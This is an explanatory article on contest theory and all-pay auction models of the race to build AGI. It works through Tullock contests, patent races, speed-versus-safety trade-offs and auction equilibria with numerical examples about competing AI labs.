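# Contest theory and all-pay auction models of the AGI race

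## The race as a contest with sunk costs and one prize

Contest theory is the branch of economics that studies competitions in which every participant spends effort or money it can't recover, and only some of them win. Konrad's *Strategy in contests* lists lawsuits, election campaigns, promotion within a firm, sport, war, and research and development (R&D) as examples. Since the early 2010s, economists and philosophers have used the same tools to study the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that could do a wide range of mental work at or above the human level. They mostly use two models. In a Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, more effort raises a participant's chance of winning but never guarantees it. In an all-pay auction, the participant who makes the largest effort is certain to win, and the losers can't recover what they spent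 either.

AI development resembles a contest in three ways. First, a developer that comes second cannot recover what it spent on research, so that spending is a sunk cost. Second, there are few serious contenders, so each one's sensible budget depends on what the others are likely to do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs, and *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms. Third, developers expect whoever reaches AGI first to gain far more than the rest. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (University of Chicago, 2026) describes a recent model that starts from the premise that firms see enormous value in being first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, with a large prize for the winner alone and little upside for anyone who follows.

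### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Corchón's *The theory of contests* defines a contest by five parts: the players, their possible actions, a prize, a rule that turns everyone's actions into chances of winning, and the cost of each action. The action is usually called effort, and in most of the theory it means resources spent to win. The prize is what the winner gains compared with losing. A player's expected payoff is its chance of winning times the prize, minus the cost of its effort.

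Suppose that two labs compete for a prize worth $100 billion. Each can spend either $10 billion or $30 billion, and a lab's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If both spend 10, each wins half the time and comes out 50 − 10 = 40 ahead on average. If one of them goes up to 30 while the other stays at 10, its chance rises to three in four and its payoff to 75 − 30 = 45. One lab's average payoffs, in billions of dollars, are these:

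| | Rival spends 10 | Rival spends 30 |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab spends 10** | 40 | 15 |
| **Lab spends 30** | 45 | 20 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, taking the others' actions as given. Spending 30 is the best response to a rival who spends 10, since it yields 45 rather than 40, and also to a rival who spends 30, since it yields 20 rather than 15. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's action is a best response to the others' actions, so no player can gain by changing only their own. The only Nash equilibrium in this example is for both labs to spend 30. Each would do better if both spent 10, because the odds would still be even and each would keep another $20 billion.

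The heads of two AI companies have described a similar bind. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, a questioner asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about advocating a pause if every competitor were sure to pause too. "I think so," Hassabis answered. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. (The reason Amodei gave for wanting a slowdown was the good of the world, which the two labs in the table leave out of their sums.)

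Some contests have no equilibrium of this simple kind. One example is a contest between the same two labs for the same prize, in which each can spend any amount and the one that spends more wins. If one lab spends $30 billion, the other's best response is to spend slightly more. The first lab's best response is then to spend slightly more than that, and so on until spending approaches $100 billion, where winning is no longer profitable and one lab does better by spending nothing. But then the other lab can win by spending almost nothing, and the cycle repeats.

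Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, showed that such a contest has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, meaning that each contender chooses its action at random with set probabilities. With two labs, each picks a budget between zero and $100 billion, with every amount equally likely. A lab that spends $40 billion against such a rival wins 40 percent of the time, so its average winnings are $40 billion, which just covers the cost. The same holds for every other amount in the range, so neither lab has a reason to prefer one budget to another. The randomness makes more sense as a way of describing secrecy than as a literal account of how labs set budgets, because when the larger budget always wins, a rival can beat any budget it can foresee.

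### From lobbying to patent races

Contest theory grew out of worries about lobbying. Firms spend money to win import quotas, monopolies and other favors from governments, but the spending only determines who gets the favor and produces nothing. Economists call this rent-seeking. Corchón traces the theory to Tullock's 1967 and 1980 papers on the subject and a 1974 paper by Anne Krueger. Tullock's 1980 paper supplied the formula in which a contestant's odds of winning depend on its share of the total effort. Researchers have since applied the formula well beyond lobbying. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024), for example, applies it to Bitcoin mining.

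Hillman and Samet brought the all-pay auction into the same debate a few years later. Earlier writers had mostly treated lobbying as open to anyone. Hillman and Samet pointed out that connections, incumbency and political advantage often restrict it to a few contenders, and they worked out how much those contenders would spend if the biggest spender won.

Economists who studied innovation had meanwhile arrived at something very similar. In the patent race of Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, each firm pays a sum x up front for a random completion date. The more it pays, the higher its rate h(x), which is the chance per unit of time that it makes the invention. The firm with the earliest date takes the prize. Firm i's chance of being that firm is

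h(xᵢ) / [h(x₁) + h(x₂) + … + h(xₙ)],

so a lab whose spending gives it twice the rate of its only rival finishes first two times in three. This has the same form as Tullock's formula, though Loury derived it from the timing of discoveries and Tullock was thinking about lobbyists. Two decades later, as He and colleagues note, the economists Baye and Hoppe identified conditions under which patent races and Tullock contests are strategically the same game.

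The patent-race papers also contain an early warning about speed. Loury found that too many firms enter and that each spends more than is best for the group as a whole, because it ignores how its spending hurts the others' prospects. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, concluded that competition in research can push innovation past the socially optimal level and make research too fast. They added that firms may take too little risk, but they meant the risk that a project fails, not the risk in the AI literature that an invention harms everyone.

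Reinganum objected that models of this type are static, with each firm choosing one level of investment and keeping to it, although a rival may win at any moment and a sensible firm would adjust its spending as the race unfolds. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model of a race between AI teams, kept the single simultaneous choice. Fudenberg and Koh drop it and let each firm watch its rival and decide when to stop.

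### Where AI fits the textbook contest badly

In the simplest contest model, there is one winner, the prize has a fixed size, and effort is useful only for winning. None of these assumptions fits AI development well.

So far the market shows little sign of a single winner. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, reports usage on OpenRouter, a platform that routes requests to many companies' models. A dozen suppliers share the traffic; the largest has 19 percent and no other reaches 16. In the same study's sample, Chinese organizations released 79 of the 164 frontier models of 2025 and American ones 68, so even the assumption of few contenders depends on who counts as one. This is weak evidence about AGI, because OpenRouter is only one platform and today's market shares are a poor guide to what the first AGI would be worth to its owner.

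The one-winner assumption also matters less than it seems. Corchón and Polborn, in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), both point out that a contest formula can describe shares of a prize as well as chances of winning all of it. A lab that cares only about average returns will pay as much for a 30 percent chance at $100 billion as for a certain $30 billion. But a reward it would collect even if it lost reduces its effort, because the lab competes only for the difference between the winning and losing payoffs.

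In several models of the AI race, that gap is a parameter that can vary. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country that wins safely gets 1 and one that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. Armstrong and colleagues call the corresponding parameter enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at 1, it considers a rival's success no better than a disaster. Gan assumes that the contested prize is half of the industry's value.

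The fixed prize is harder to defend. A more capable system should be worth more, so racing harder should increase the prize. Corchón's general model allows for this by letting the prize equal a fixed sum plus some multiple of the contestants' combined effort. Suppose the two labs from before can spend any amount, and their odds of winning are proportional to their spending. With the prize fixed at $100 billion, each spends $25 billion in equilibrium. If every dollar that either lab spends adds 50 cents to the prize, each spends $50 billion and the prize grows to $150 billion. Each lab still comes out only $25 billion ahead on average, as before, because their combined spending rises by as much as the prize does.

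Effort can also make winning worth less, if the chance of a catastrophe that would ruin every contestant rises the harder they all race. Polborn knew of no earlier contest model in which a contestant's effort changes the probability of a catastrophe as well as the odds of winning.

The assumption that effort is worthless unless it wins suits lobbying far better than research. Corchón separates contests that produce nothing useful, such as a fight over a monopoly, from those that produce something useful, such as R&D. A planner who cared about social welfare would stop many contests of the first kind and might subsidize many of the second. AI spending belongs at least partly with R&D, because the chips used to train a new model can also serve paying customers, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm that stops racing keeps earning from the technology it has already built.

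One of their examples separates the two motives. Each firm earns a share of a prize that grows with its own technology. When the firms are level, the proportional gain from advancing further is β + γ/2, where β is the rate at which the firm's own prize grows with its technology and γ measures how sharply the shares respond to a lead. Without rivalry, γ is zero, but the firm still gains β from advancing.

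A lab that earns back half of its spending through sales, whether or not it wins the race, behaves as though effort cost half as much. In the two-lab example, its equilibrium spending doubles, as it did with the growing prize. Leaving catastrophe aside, the textbook contest is likely to understate how much AI developers spend. It overstates how much of that spending society wastes, although the duplicated research Loury describes is wasted even when the invention is useful.

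### Spending to win and cutting corners to win

In writing about AI races, "effort" can mean two different things. One is spending money, chips and researchers' time, as described so far. The other is corner-cutting, or giving up safety to become faster or stronger. A lab that skips a round of safety tests can gain time without spending anything, but it raises the chance of a disaster, and much of the harm would fall on other people.

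The models differ in which of these a developer chooses. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, nobody spends anything. Each team has a random capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which turns out well with probability s. For example, a team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.5 scores 0.1 and loses to a less capable team with capability 0.5 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.2 and then has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster.

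Polborn uses Tullock's formula with different inputs. Each player decides how far to loosen the restraints on its technology, at no direct cost, and looser restraints make the technology stronger. The chance of catastrophe depends on the least restrained player. Players hold back only because they fear that catastrophe, whereas in Tullock's contest they hold back because they have to pay to compete.

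Polborn also considers what would happen if the dangerous activity were a costly investment. When corner-cutting is costless, all players in equilibrium choose the same level of restraint, even if some care much more about winning than others. If it has a direct cost, those who care much less may do less of it. Costless corner-cutting also leads everyone to abandon restraint entirely if a small advantage is decisive enough, however little they value winning. This result no longer holds once the activity is sufficiently expensive.

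Other models blend the two. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides a limited stock of resources between speed and safety. Gan holds the safety share of computing power fixed, at 5 percent in the baseline, and lets labs choose the share that goes to capability research. A lab in that model can endanger everyone without cutting its safety work, because faster progress leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up before more dangerous systems arrive.

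A policy may affect one kind of effort but not the other. A tax on computing power makes racing more expensive for a lab that is choosing how much to spend, but the model of Armstrong and colleagues includes no spending to tax. Where speed and safety draw on the same budget, extra resources can make the race safer in some markets with few competitors, according to the University of Chicago account, because firms can spend more on both.

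Economists who design contests have usually wanted to increase effort, as the sponsor of a research prize does, but a regulator worried about a dangerous race usually wants to reduce it. Many of the economists' recommendations therefore have to be reversed before they apply to AGI.

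## How spending is turned into a chance of winning

How much a lab spends depends on how much each extra dollar improves its odds of winning. Contest theorists call the formula that relates spending to those odds a contest success function. In *Contest Functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya compare it to a factory's production function, except that the output is a probability and each contestant's input reduces the others' chances. The choice of formula greatly affects predicted spending. For the same two labs and $100 billion prize, one standard formula has each lab spend $25 billion in equilibrium, and another allows an equilibrium in which both spend nothing.

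### Tullock's formula

In a Tullock contest with n contestants, contestant i wins with probability

xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ),

where x is effort and r measures decisiveness, or how strongly an advantage in effort raises the chance of winning. At r = 1, a lab's chance is its share of total spending. At r = 0, spending makes no difference and the contest is a lottery. As r grows without limit, the contest approaches an all-pay auction.

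If a lab spends x for a chance p of winning a prize worth V, its expected payoff is pV − x.

1. Differentiating the formula shows that one more dollar raises p by r·p(1 − p)/x. The term p(1 − p) is largest at even odds, so for a given budget an extra dollar does most in a close race.
2. At the best budget, the last dollar adds exactly one dollar to expected winnings. This means that V·r·p(1 − p)/x = 1, or x = r·p(1 − p)·V.
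3. If all the labs spend the same amount, each wins with probability 1/n. Substituting 1/n for p gives x = r(n − 1)V/n².

Each lab's average payoff is then V/n − x, which equals V[n − r(n − 1)]/n². A lab can spend nothing and break even, so it will not accept a negative payoff. The equilibrium therefore exists only if r is at most n/(n − 1). That limit is 2 for two labs and 1.5 for three, and it approaches 1 as more labs enter.

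With two labs and a prize of $100 billion, the results are as follows, in billions of dollars:

| Decisiveness | Chance of winning if a lab outspends its rival two to one | Each lab's equilibrium spending | Each lab's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **r = 0.5** | 59% | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| **r = 1** | 67% | 25 | 25 |
| **r = 2** | 80% | 50 | 0 |

The labs' chances are even in every row, so the extra spending further down the table doesn't improve either lab's chance of winning. At r = 3, by the formula, each lab would spend $75 billion and lose $25 billion on average. No pair of fixed budgets is then stable, and the labs choose their budgets at random, as in the all-pay auction.

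When r, the exponent on spending, is above 1, small efforts are also poor value. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) showed that each extra dollar then adds more to the chance of winning than the one before, up to a point. At r = 2, that point comes when a lab spends 58 percent as much as its rival and has a one-in-four chance. If the prize is worth $100 billion and the rival spends $50 billion, a lab that spends $25 billion wins only a fifth of the time and loses $5 billion on average. It would do better to match the rival or stay out.

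### When only the gap counts

Tullock's formula depends on the ratio of the contestants' efforts. Hirshleifer pointed out that the outcome could depend on the difference between them instead. In this difference form, also called the logit form, the first of two contestants wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp[k(x₂ − x₁)]),

where k measures decisiveness. Each extra unit of lead multiplies the leader's odds by the same factor. If spending is in billions of dollars and k is 0.04, a lead of $10 billion gives odds of about 1.5 to 1, whatever the two budgets are. The two forms can disagree sharply about the bigger spender's chances:

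| Budgets ($ billion) | Ratio form, r = 1 | Difference form, k = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| **20 against 10** | 67% | 60% |
| **40 against 20** | 67% | 69% |
| **120 against 110** | 52% | 60% |
| **10 against 0** | 100% | 60% |

The last row has the largest consequences. In the ratio form, two labs that spend nothing can never be in equilibrium, because either could raise its chance from 50 to 100 percent by spending one dollar. In the difference form, two labs that spend nothing can be in equilibrium if the prize is $100 billion. The first billion dollars a lab spends adds about one percentage point to its chance, which is worth about $1 billion, and each later billion adds less, so neither lab gains by starting to spend.

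Hirshleifer also worked out a case in which the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. In the difference form, the side that values it less spends nothing, while the other spends about 66 and wins 93 percent of the time. In the ratio form with r = 1, the side that values it less spends 16, while the other spends 64 and wins 80 percent of the time.

Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited battles on open ground with full information, and the difference form suited conflicts where the loser can hide or the winner tires. For AI, the choice depends partly on whether the model compares labs' spending or the dates they reach the finish. The ratio form is convenient for spending because it gives the same odds whether budgets are in dollars or yuan. Dates have no natural zero, so the ratio of two dates means little. Gan uses the difference form partly because it leaves every lab's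 odds unchanged if they all finish a month earlier.

The two forms are more closely related than they look in the table, because, as Jia and colleagues note, taking logarithms converts one into the other. Suppose that each doubling of a lab's spending adds 10 points to its model's capability, and that each 10-point lead doubles its odds of winning. The contest is then a difference contest in capability and a Tullock contest in spending, with r = 1. If each 10-point lead quadrupled the odds, r would be 2. The decisiveness of spending therefore depends on both how much capability extra money buys and how much a lead in capability improves the odds.

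The same conversion helps with the jump at zero, because an effort of 0 on the difference scale becomes an effort of 1 on the ratio scale. Lagziel (2025), in *Minimal Effort in Micro-Founded Tullock Contests*, argues that when Tullock's formula is derived from noisy performance in this way, the minimum effort should be one, not zero. A lab then can't guarantee a win by spending one dollar against a rival that makes the minimum effort.

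### Axioms, experiments and luck

Economists have tried to justify these formulas in two ways, by listing properties that a reasonable contest should have and by modeling the process that produces a winner. *Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) takes the first, axiomatic approach. The key axiom is independence from irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the odds between any two contestants depend only on their own efforts. Suppose three labs spend 30, 20 and 50 in a Tullock contest with r = 1. If the third withdraws, the others' chances rise from 30 and 20 percent to 60 and 40 percent, but the odds between them stay at three to two.

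A further property determines which of the two forms results. It is the ratio form if multiplying everyone's effort by the same number leaves the odds unchanged, and the difference form if adding the same amount to everyone's effort does.

The independence axiom may not hold for research. If labs A and B pursue different ideas, exactly one of which will work, and both ideas are equally likely to be the right one, each lab has a 50% chance of winning. If a third lab copies A's idea and is just as good at it, A's chance falls to 25% while B's stays at 50%. This changes the odds between A and B, which violates the axiom. Jia and colleagues report that some studies of real contests have also found violations.

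In Fullerton and McAfee's (1999) model of research, each firm pays for a number of experiments, each experiment produces an idea of random quality, and the firm with the best idea wins. If one firm runs 30 experiments and its rival runs 10, each of the 40 ideas is equally likely to be the best, so the first firm has a 75% chance of winning. This is Tullock's formula with r = 1, and it holds for any distribution of idea quality.

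Baye and Hoppe (2003) extended the result to a prize that depends on the quality of the winning idea. More experiments then make the prize larger on average, but each one adds less than the one before. If quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the best of 10 ideas averages about 91 and the best of 40 about 98.

They also showed that a patent race like Loury's becomes equivalent to a Tullock contest as the discount rate, which makes later discoveries worth less, approaches zero. This holds if a firm's discovery rate is its spending raised to a power r of at most 1. Research with diminishing returns therefore gives no reason to assume a very decisive contest.

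Higher values of r need a different justification, such as luck playing little part in the contest. In a derivation by Jia, a contestant's performance is its effort multiplied by a random shock, and the best performance wins. If the shocks come from one particular family of distributions, the chance of winning follows Tullock's formula, and r is higher when the shocks vary less. By this reasoning, r would be high if a lab could predict a model's capability from the size of its training budget, and low if success depended mainly on which lab happened to find the right idea.

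These derivations assume that a lab commits to its research budget in advance. In *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026), contestants see the result of each experiment before deciding whether to pay for another. Suppose two labs compete for $100 billion and each experiment costs $1 billion. In equilibrium, each lab keeps experimenting until it gets a result in the top 2 percent. That takes 50 experiments on average, so the two labs' combined spending averages $100 billion, the full value of the prize. If they had to fix the number of experiments beforehand, each would run only 25.

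When Ozdenoren and Erkurt limit the number of tries, the contestants keep some of the prize. They mention AI labs tuning model architectures as a similar case, with the important differences that the prize isn't fixed and more than one firm can profit.

### Races that nobody wins

The formulas so far always produce a winner, but every lab could fail to build AGI. The usual fix is to add a constant s to the denominator, so that with r = 1 a lab's chance of winning is its own spending divided by the sum of s and all labs' spending. The chance that no lab wins is s divided by the same sum. With two labs, a prize of $100 billion and s = $20 billion, each lab spends $22.7 billion and wins about 35 percent of the time. About 31 percent of races have no winner.

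In *Tournaments with a Standard* (Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang, 2024), a contestant must meet a minimum standard to win. In the version with experiments, suppose each experiment has a 5 percent chance of reaching AGI. If one lab runs 30 experiments and another runs 10, the chance that all 40 fail is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 percent. The larger lab wins three-quarters of the remaining cases, so its overall chance of winning is about 65 percent. Drugov and colleagues show that a patent race with a deadline, in which inventions made after the deadline earn nothing, works the same way.

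The possibility of failure can raise or lower spending. The constant s lowered each lab's budget from $25 billion to $22.7 billion. In Tullock's contest, the standard that Drugov and colleagues recommend would instead raise it to $28.4 billion, because the standard is a fixed level of performance that a lab can reach with enough effort, whereas s acts like another rival whose performance also depends on luck. They chose that standard to maximize effort, so it would not suit a regulator who wants a slower race.

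The outcome in these formulas where nobody wins also has little in common with an AI catastrophe. More spending always makes that outcome less likely, but in a dangerous race more effort can make it more likely that everybody loses.

### How decisive is spending on AI?

Nobody has a good estimate of r for the AGI race, and one will probably be hard to get. Jia and colleagues find little empirical work on contest formulas of any kind, partly because researchers can rarely observe effort. Instead, they use stand-ins such as troop numbers or money. A lab's total computing budget would be a rough stand-in at best, since part of it goes to serving customers.

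Contestants also adjust their effort as a contest unfolds. In a study of professional basketball, Jia excluded games in which one team led by at least 20 points after three quarters, because coaches often rest their best players once a game is decided. Jia also excluded games from the last weeks of the regular season, when some teams had little left to play for. AI labs may likewise raise more money when they fall behind or cut back when they give up, so a correlation between spending and success won't show how much spending causes success. The race to build the first AGI will also have only one result, whereas basketball provides thousands of games to study.

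Market shares alone are not enough to estimate r, which measures how strongly spending affects shares in a Tullock contest. In the OpenRouter figures, the leader has 19 percent of the market. If the runner-up had exactly 16 percent, the leader could have reached its share by spending 19 percent more than the runner-up with r = 1, 41 percent more with r = 0.5, or only 6 percent more with r = 3. A market could be fairly even because spending matters little, or because it matters a great deal and the leading companies spent similar amounts.

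The time a follower needs to catch up is more informative about capability, but it doesn't determine how the prize is divided either. With a sensitivity to arrival dates of 7.5 percent a month, which Gan fits to an assumed racing speed, a lab three months ahead of its only rival would win the prize 56 percent of the time. If each month of lead multiplied its odds by e, or about 2.7, the same three-month lead would give it a 95 percent chance of winning.

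A short lag may still mean a large gap in capability. In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Progress accelerates so much that the halfway point comes only after about 15 months, so a rival three months behind on the same path would be only about halfway there when the leader finished. Those three months might decide most of the prize if the leader could use its finished system to lock in customers or pull further ahead, but very little of it if customers could easily switch to the rival's model once it arrived.

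## The all-pay auction, where the largest effort wins outright

If even the smallest lead decided the whole prize, the race to AGI would be an all-pay auction, in which each lab chooses its budget, or bid, without seeing its rival's. (Armstrong and colleagues' race also goes to the highest score, but it isn't an all-pay auction, because a team that gives up safety and then loses pays nothing for having done so.)

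Hillman and Samet showed that when two labs value the prize equally, in equilibrium each picks its bid at random, with every amount between zero and the prize's full value equally likely. The equilibrium is different when one lab has more to gain.

### Two labs with values of 100 and 60

Suppose winning is worth $100 billion to lab A and $60 billion to lab B, and each knows the other's value. Again, no pair of fixed bids is an equilibrium, because a lab that isn't sure to win would either outbid its rival or bid zero, and a lab whose rival bids zero would cut its own bid to almost zero.

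*Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers* (Hillman and Riley, 1989) and *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) study the mixed equilibrium for bidders who value the prize differently. The reasoning below is for two bidders, with amounts in billions of dollars.

1. B never bids more than 60, because it would lose money even if it won. A can therefore win for certain by bidding just over 60, so its payoff in equilibrium is at least 40.
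2. The labs can't both bid exactly zero some of the time, since either would gain by bidding slightly more. At least one lab's lowest bids therefore almost always lose. All the bids that a lab uses must pay equally well, so that lab's payoff is zero, and it must be B.
3. A's bids must run all the way up to 60. If A never went above 50, B could win for certain at just over 50 and make a profit. A bid of 60 earns A exactly 40, so all its other bids must earn 40 too.
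4. Let G_B(x) be the chance that B bids no more than x. A's payoff from bidding x is 100·G_B(x) − x = 40, which gives G_B(x) = (40 + x)/100. The same reasoning for B gives 60·G_A(x) − x = 0, or G_A(x) = x/60.

A's bid is thus equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 60. B bids nothing with probability 0.4, and otherwise chooses evenly from the same range. Neither lab can improve on this by favoring some bids over others:

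| Bid | A's chance of winning | A's average payoff | B's chance of winning | B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Just above 0** | 40% | 40 − 0 = 40 | 0% | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| **20** | 60% | 60 − 20 = 40 | 33% | 20 − 20 = 0 |
| **40** | 80% | 80 − 40 = 40 | 67% | 40 − 40 = 0 |
| **60** | 100% | 100 − 60 = 40 | 100% | 60 − 60 = 0 |

A spends 30 on average. B takes part 60 percent of the time and spends 30 on average when it does, so its overall average is 18. It wins half the contests it enters, which gives it a 30 percent chance overall. Its average winnings are also 18, so it breaks even on average. In a Tullock contest with r = 1 and the same two values, B would gain about 8 on average.

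A's bids don't depend on how much A values the prize, because they have to leave B indifferent, and that depends only on B's value. If A's value doubled to 200, A would bid as before, and B would respond by staying out 70 percent of the time.

Baye and colleagues point out that the different values can also stand for different abilities. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to both labs, but B has to spend $5 billion to make the progress that A makes for $3 billion. B would spend at most 100, which buys the progress A could buy for 60, so the equilibrium is the same when bids are measured in progress. In dollars, each lab now spends 30 on average, but A still wins 70 percent of the time.

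### Three or more labs

If a third lab, C, values the prize at 50, it stays out. A bid of 50 would beat A 83 percent of the time, B 90 percent of the time, and both 75 percent of the time. C's average winnings would be 37.5, which is 12.5 less than its bid. Smaller bids lose money too. Hillman and Riley used this effect to explain why so few lobbyists compete for political favors and why they spend so little compared with what the favors are worth.

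Ties between labs complicate matters. Hillman and Samet had claimed that bidders with equal values either all follow the same strategy or leave the contest to some of their number, who do. Baye and colleagues found a continuum of other equilibria. With three labs that all value the prize at 100, these are three of the possibilities:

| | Average bids of A and B | Average bid of C |
|---|---|---|
| **All three follow the same strategy** | 33 each | 33 |
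| **C stays out half the time and otherwise bids at least 25** | 35 each | 29 |
| **C always stays out** | 50 each | 0 |

Combined spending averages 100 in each of these equilibria, and no lab expects to make a profit. The theory predicts this average total but not how many labs will be serious contenders.

Even the total becomes uncertain when one strong lab faces several equal, weaker ones. If the values are 100, 60 and 60, combined spending averages 48 when only one of the weaker labs takes part, and about 46 when both do and follow the same strategy. (According to *Rigging the Lobbying Process*, a politician who profits from the bids may even gain by excluding the strongest bidder.)

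### Siegel's payoff formula

Real labs differ in more than one number. One might have a strong research team but expensive computing power, while another might have started earlier. Siegel (2009), in *All-Pay Contests*, found a way to calculate what each contestant earns on average without first working out how it bids. Contestants choose scores, and each has its own cost for every score. With a single prize, the method uses three quantities:

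- A contestant's reach is the highest score it could choose without losing money if it were certain to win.
- The threshold is the second-highest reach.
- A contestant's power is what it would earn by winning with a score at the threshold.

Each contestant's expected payoff is its power, or zero if its power is negative. In the example with values of 100 and 60, the threshold is 60, A's power is 40, and B's is 0. If B's value rose to 90, A's payoff would fall to 10.

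The proof generalizes the argument for two labs. The strongest contestant can secure a payoff equal to its power by scoring just above the threshold, which nobody else can profitably match. It can't earn more, because it must sometimes score close to the threshold. Otherwise the runner-up could win at a profit.

One of Siegel's examples shows that weak contestants don't always stay out. In an AI version, three labs compete for a $100 billion prize. A score of 100 would cost A $70 billion, B $100 billion and C $140 billion, but C can reach low scores very cheaply. The threshold is 100, so A earns $30 billion on average and the others break even. If C stayed out, A and B would spread their scores over the whole range, and C could profit from a low score, so in equilibrium C must sometimes compete. Fixed bids can also be an equilibrium if one lab starts so far ahead that catching up would cost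 its rivals more than the prize, in which case the leader wins without spending anything.

The formula also implies that labs gain nothing on average from recovering part of their money after losing, because they bid more as losing becomes cheaper. Suppose a losing lab could sell its chips for half of what it had spent. With values of 100 and 60, A's average budget would rise from 30 to about 37 and B's from 18 to about 20, but their payoffs would still be 40 and 0.

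The result requires, among other conditions, that no other contestant ties with the runner-up at a power of exactly zero. In a case where two contestants do tie, Siegel constructed an equilibrium in which a third, with very low power, wins almost every time. A slight change in either of the tied contestants' values eliminates that equilibrium.

### Private values and abilities

In the models so far, every lab knows what the prize is worth to its rivals. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Incomplete Information* (Amann and Leininger, 1996) models two bidders who each know their own value but only the probability distribution of the other's. Suppose each lab's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. In equilibrium, a lab with value V bids V²/200, so it bids 18 if its value is 60 and 50 if its value is 100. Neither lab randomizes, and the lab with the higher value wins.

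The formula comes from weighing a slightly higher bid against the added chance of winning. If a lab with value V bids like a lab whose value is one unit higher, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, which is worth V/100 to it. In equilibrium, the increase in the bid must equal that gain, and adding up these increases from a value of zero to V gives a bid of V²/200.

*The effect of competition in contests* (Baranski and Goel, 2025) covers a case between the two, in which each contestant's ability is private but there are only a few possible levels. Suppose the prize is worth $100 billion and each of two labs is equally likely to be efficient, paying $1 billion for a unit of progress, or inefficient, paying $2 billion. In equilibrium, an inefficient lab aims for between 0 and 25 units and an efficient lab aims for between 25 and 75. An efficient lab always beats an inefficient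 one and earns $25 billion on average. The labs still randomize, but only because they might face a rival of the same type.

One lab may also know more than the other about what AGI would be worth to whoever builds it. Einy, Haimanko and colleagues found in *Common-Value All-Pay Auctions with Asymmetric Information* that two such bidders win equally often and spend the same on average, but the better-informed bidder earns more because it wins more often when the prize is valuable. An observer therefore couldn't tell which lab was better informed from their average budgets and success rates alone.

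### When a rival's effort changes the prize

A lab's spending may affect what its rival would gain by winning. For example, published research could improve the winner's system, while a reckless product launch could turn the public against AI and shrink the market. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (Betto and Thomas, 2023) shows how to solve two-player auctions with such effects and proves that each has only one equilibrium.

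For two equal labs competing for a $100 billion prize, their method gives an average budget of $50 billion each when neither lab's spending affects what the other would win. The average rises to about $59 billion if each dollar a lab spends adds 50 cents to what its rival would win, and falls to about $43 billion if each dollar takes away 50 cents. Neither lab makes a profit on average in any of these cases.

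The effect can also favor one side. In one of Betto and Thomas's applications, an attacker's effort damages the territory that both sides want. If the territory is worth 100, and each unit of the attacker's effort costs 1 and destroys 1, the attacker wins only 31 percent of the time, even though the defender's effort costs just as much. The attacker is most likely to win when it bids high, which is also when it inherits the most damage, while the defender tends to win when the attacker has bid little and done little damage.

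A player with higher costs can even do better than its rival. In another of their examples, one player has lower total costs at every score that matters, but above a certain score, each extra point costs it more than it costs the other player. The higher-cost player therefore bids high more often. If high bids reduce the other side's prize enough, only the higher-cost player makes a profit. A subsidy meant to help a struggling lab could backfire for the same reason.

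These models capture only part of the harm from a dangerous race. In them, a rival's effort changes the winner's payoff but can't reduce the loser's, whereas an AI catastrophe would destroy everything the losing lab still had. With more than two players, the equilibrium is also no longer unique, and payoffs can depend on which players take part.

### What a random budget could mean

According to *On the Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies in Games with Infinite Action Sets* (2021), a long-standing criticism of mixed strategies is that a player would need some device for randomizing.

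The economist John Harsanyi proposed in 1973 that a player who seems to randomize may be choosing a definite action based on a little private information. The action looks random to a rival who lacks that information. Amann and Leininger proved that in all-pay auctions, as uncertainty about how much each player values the prize disappears, the distribution of these definite bids approaches that of the mixed equilibrium.

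In one formula, a small difference in how much labs value winning can produce a large difference in their bids. If labs' values cluster near the top of the range from 0 to 100 and average 90, a lab with a value of 90 bids about 31, while a lab with a value of 100 bids 90. A lab that had just finished a promising training run might therefore triple its budget, and rivals who didn't know about the run would see no reason for the increase. But the example assumes that each lab knows its own value precisely. Nobody can estimate what AGI would be worth to within 10 percent, so a model in which labs have widely different private estimates is probably closer to the truth.

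The model requires hidden bids, but AI companies can't easily hide large data centers. If A could publicly and irrevocably commit $60 billion first, B would stay out and A would earn $40 billion, the same as with hidden bids. If B had to commit first, A could beat any bid B could afford, so B would bid nothing and A would win for almost nothing. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models AI spending as a contest over time in which firms rush to commit money early to gain a head start. In its baseline estimate, firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. In such a race, a company's budget depends partly on what its rivals have already built.

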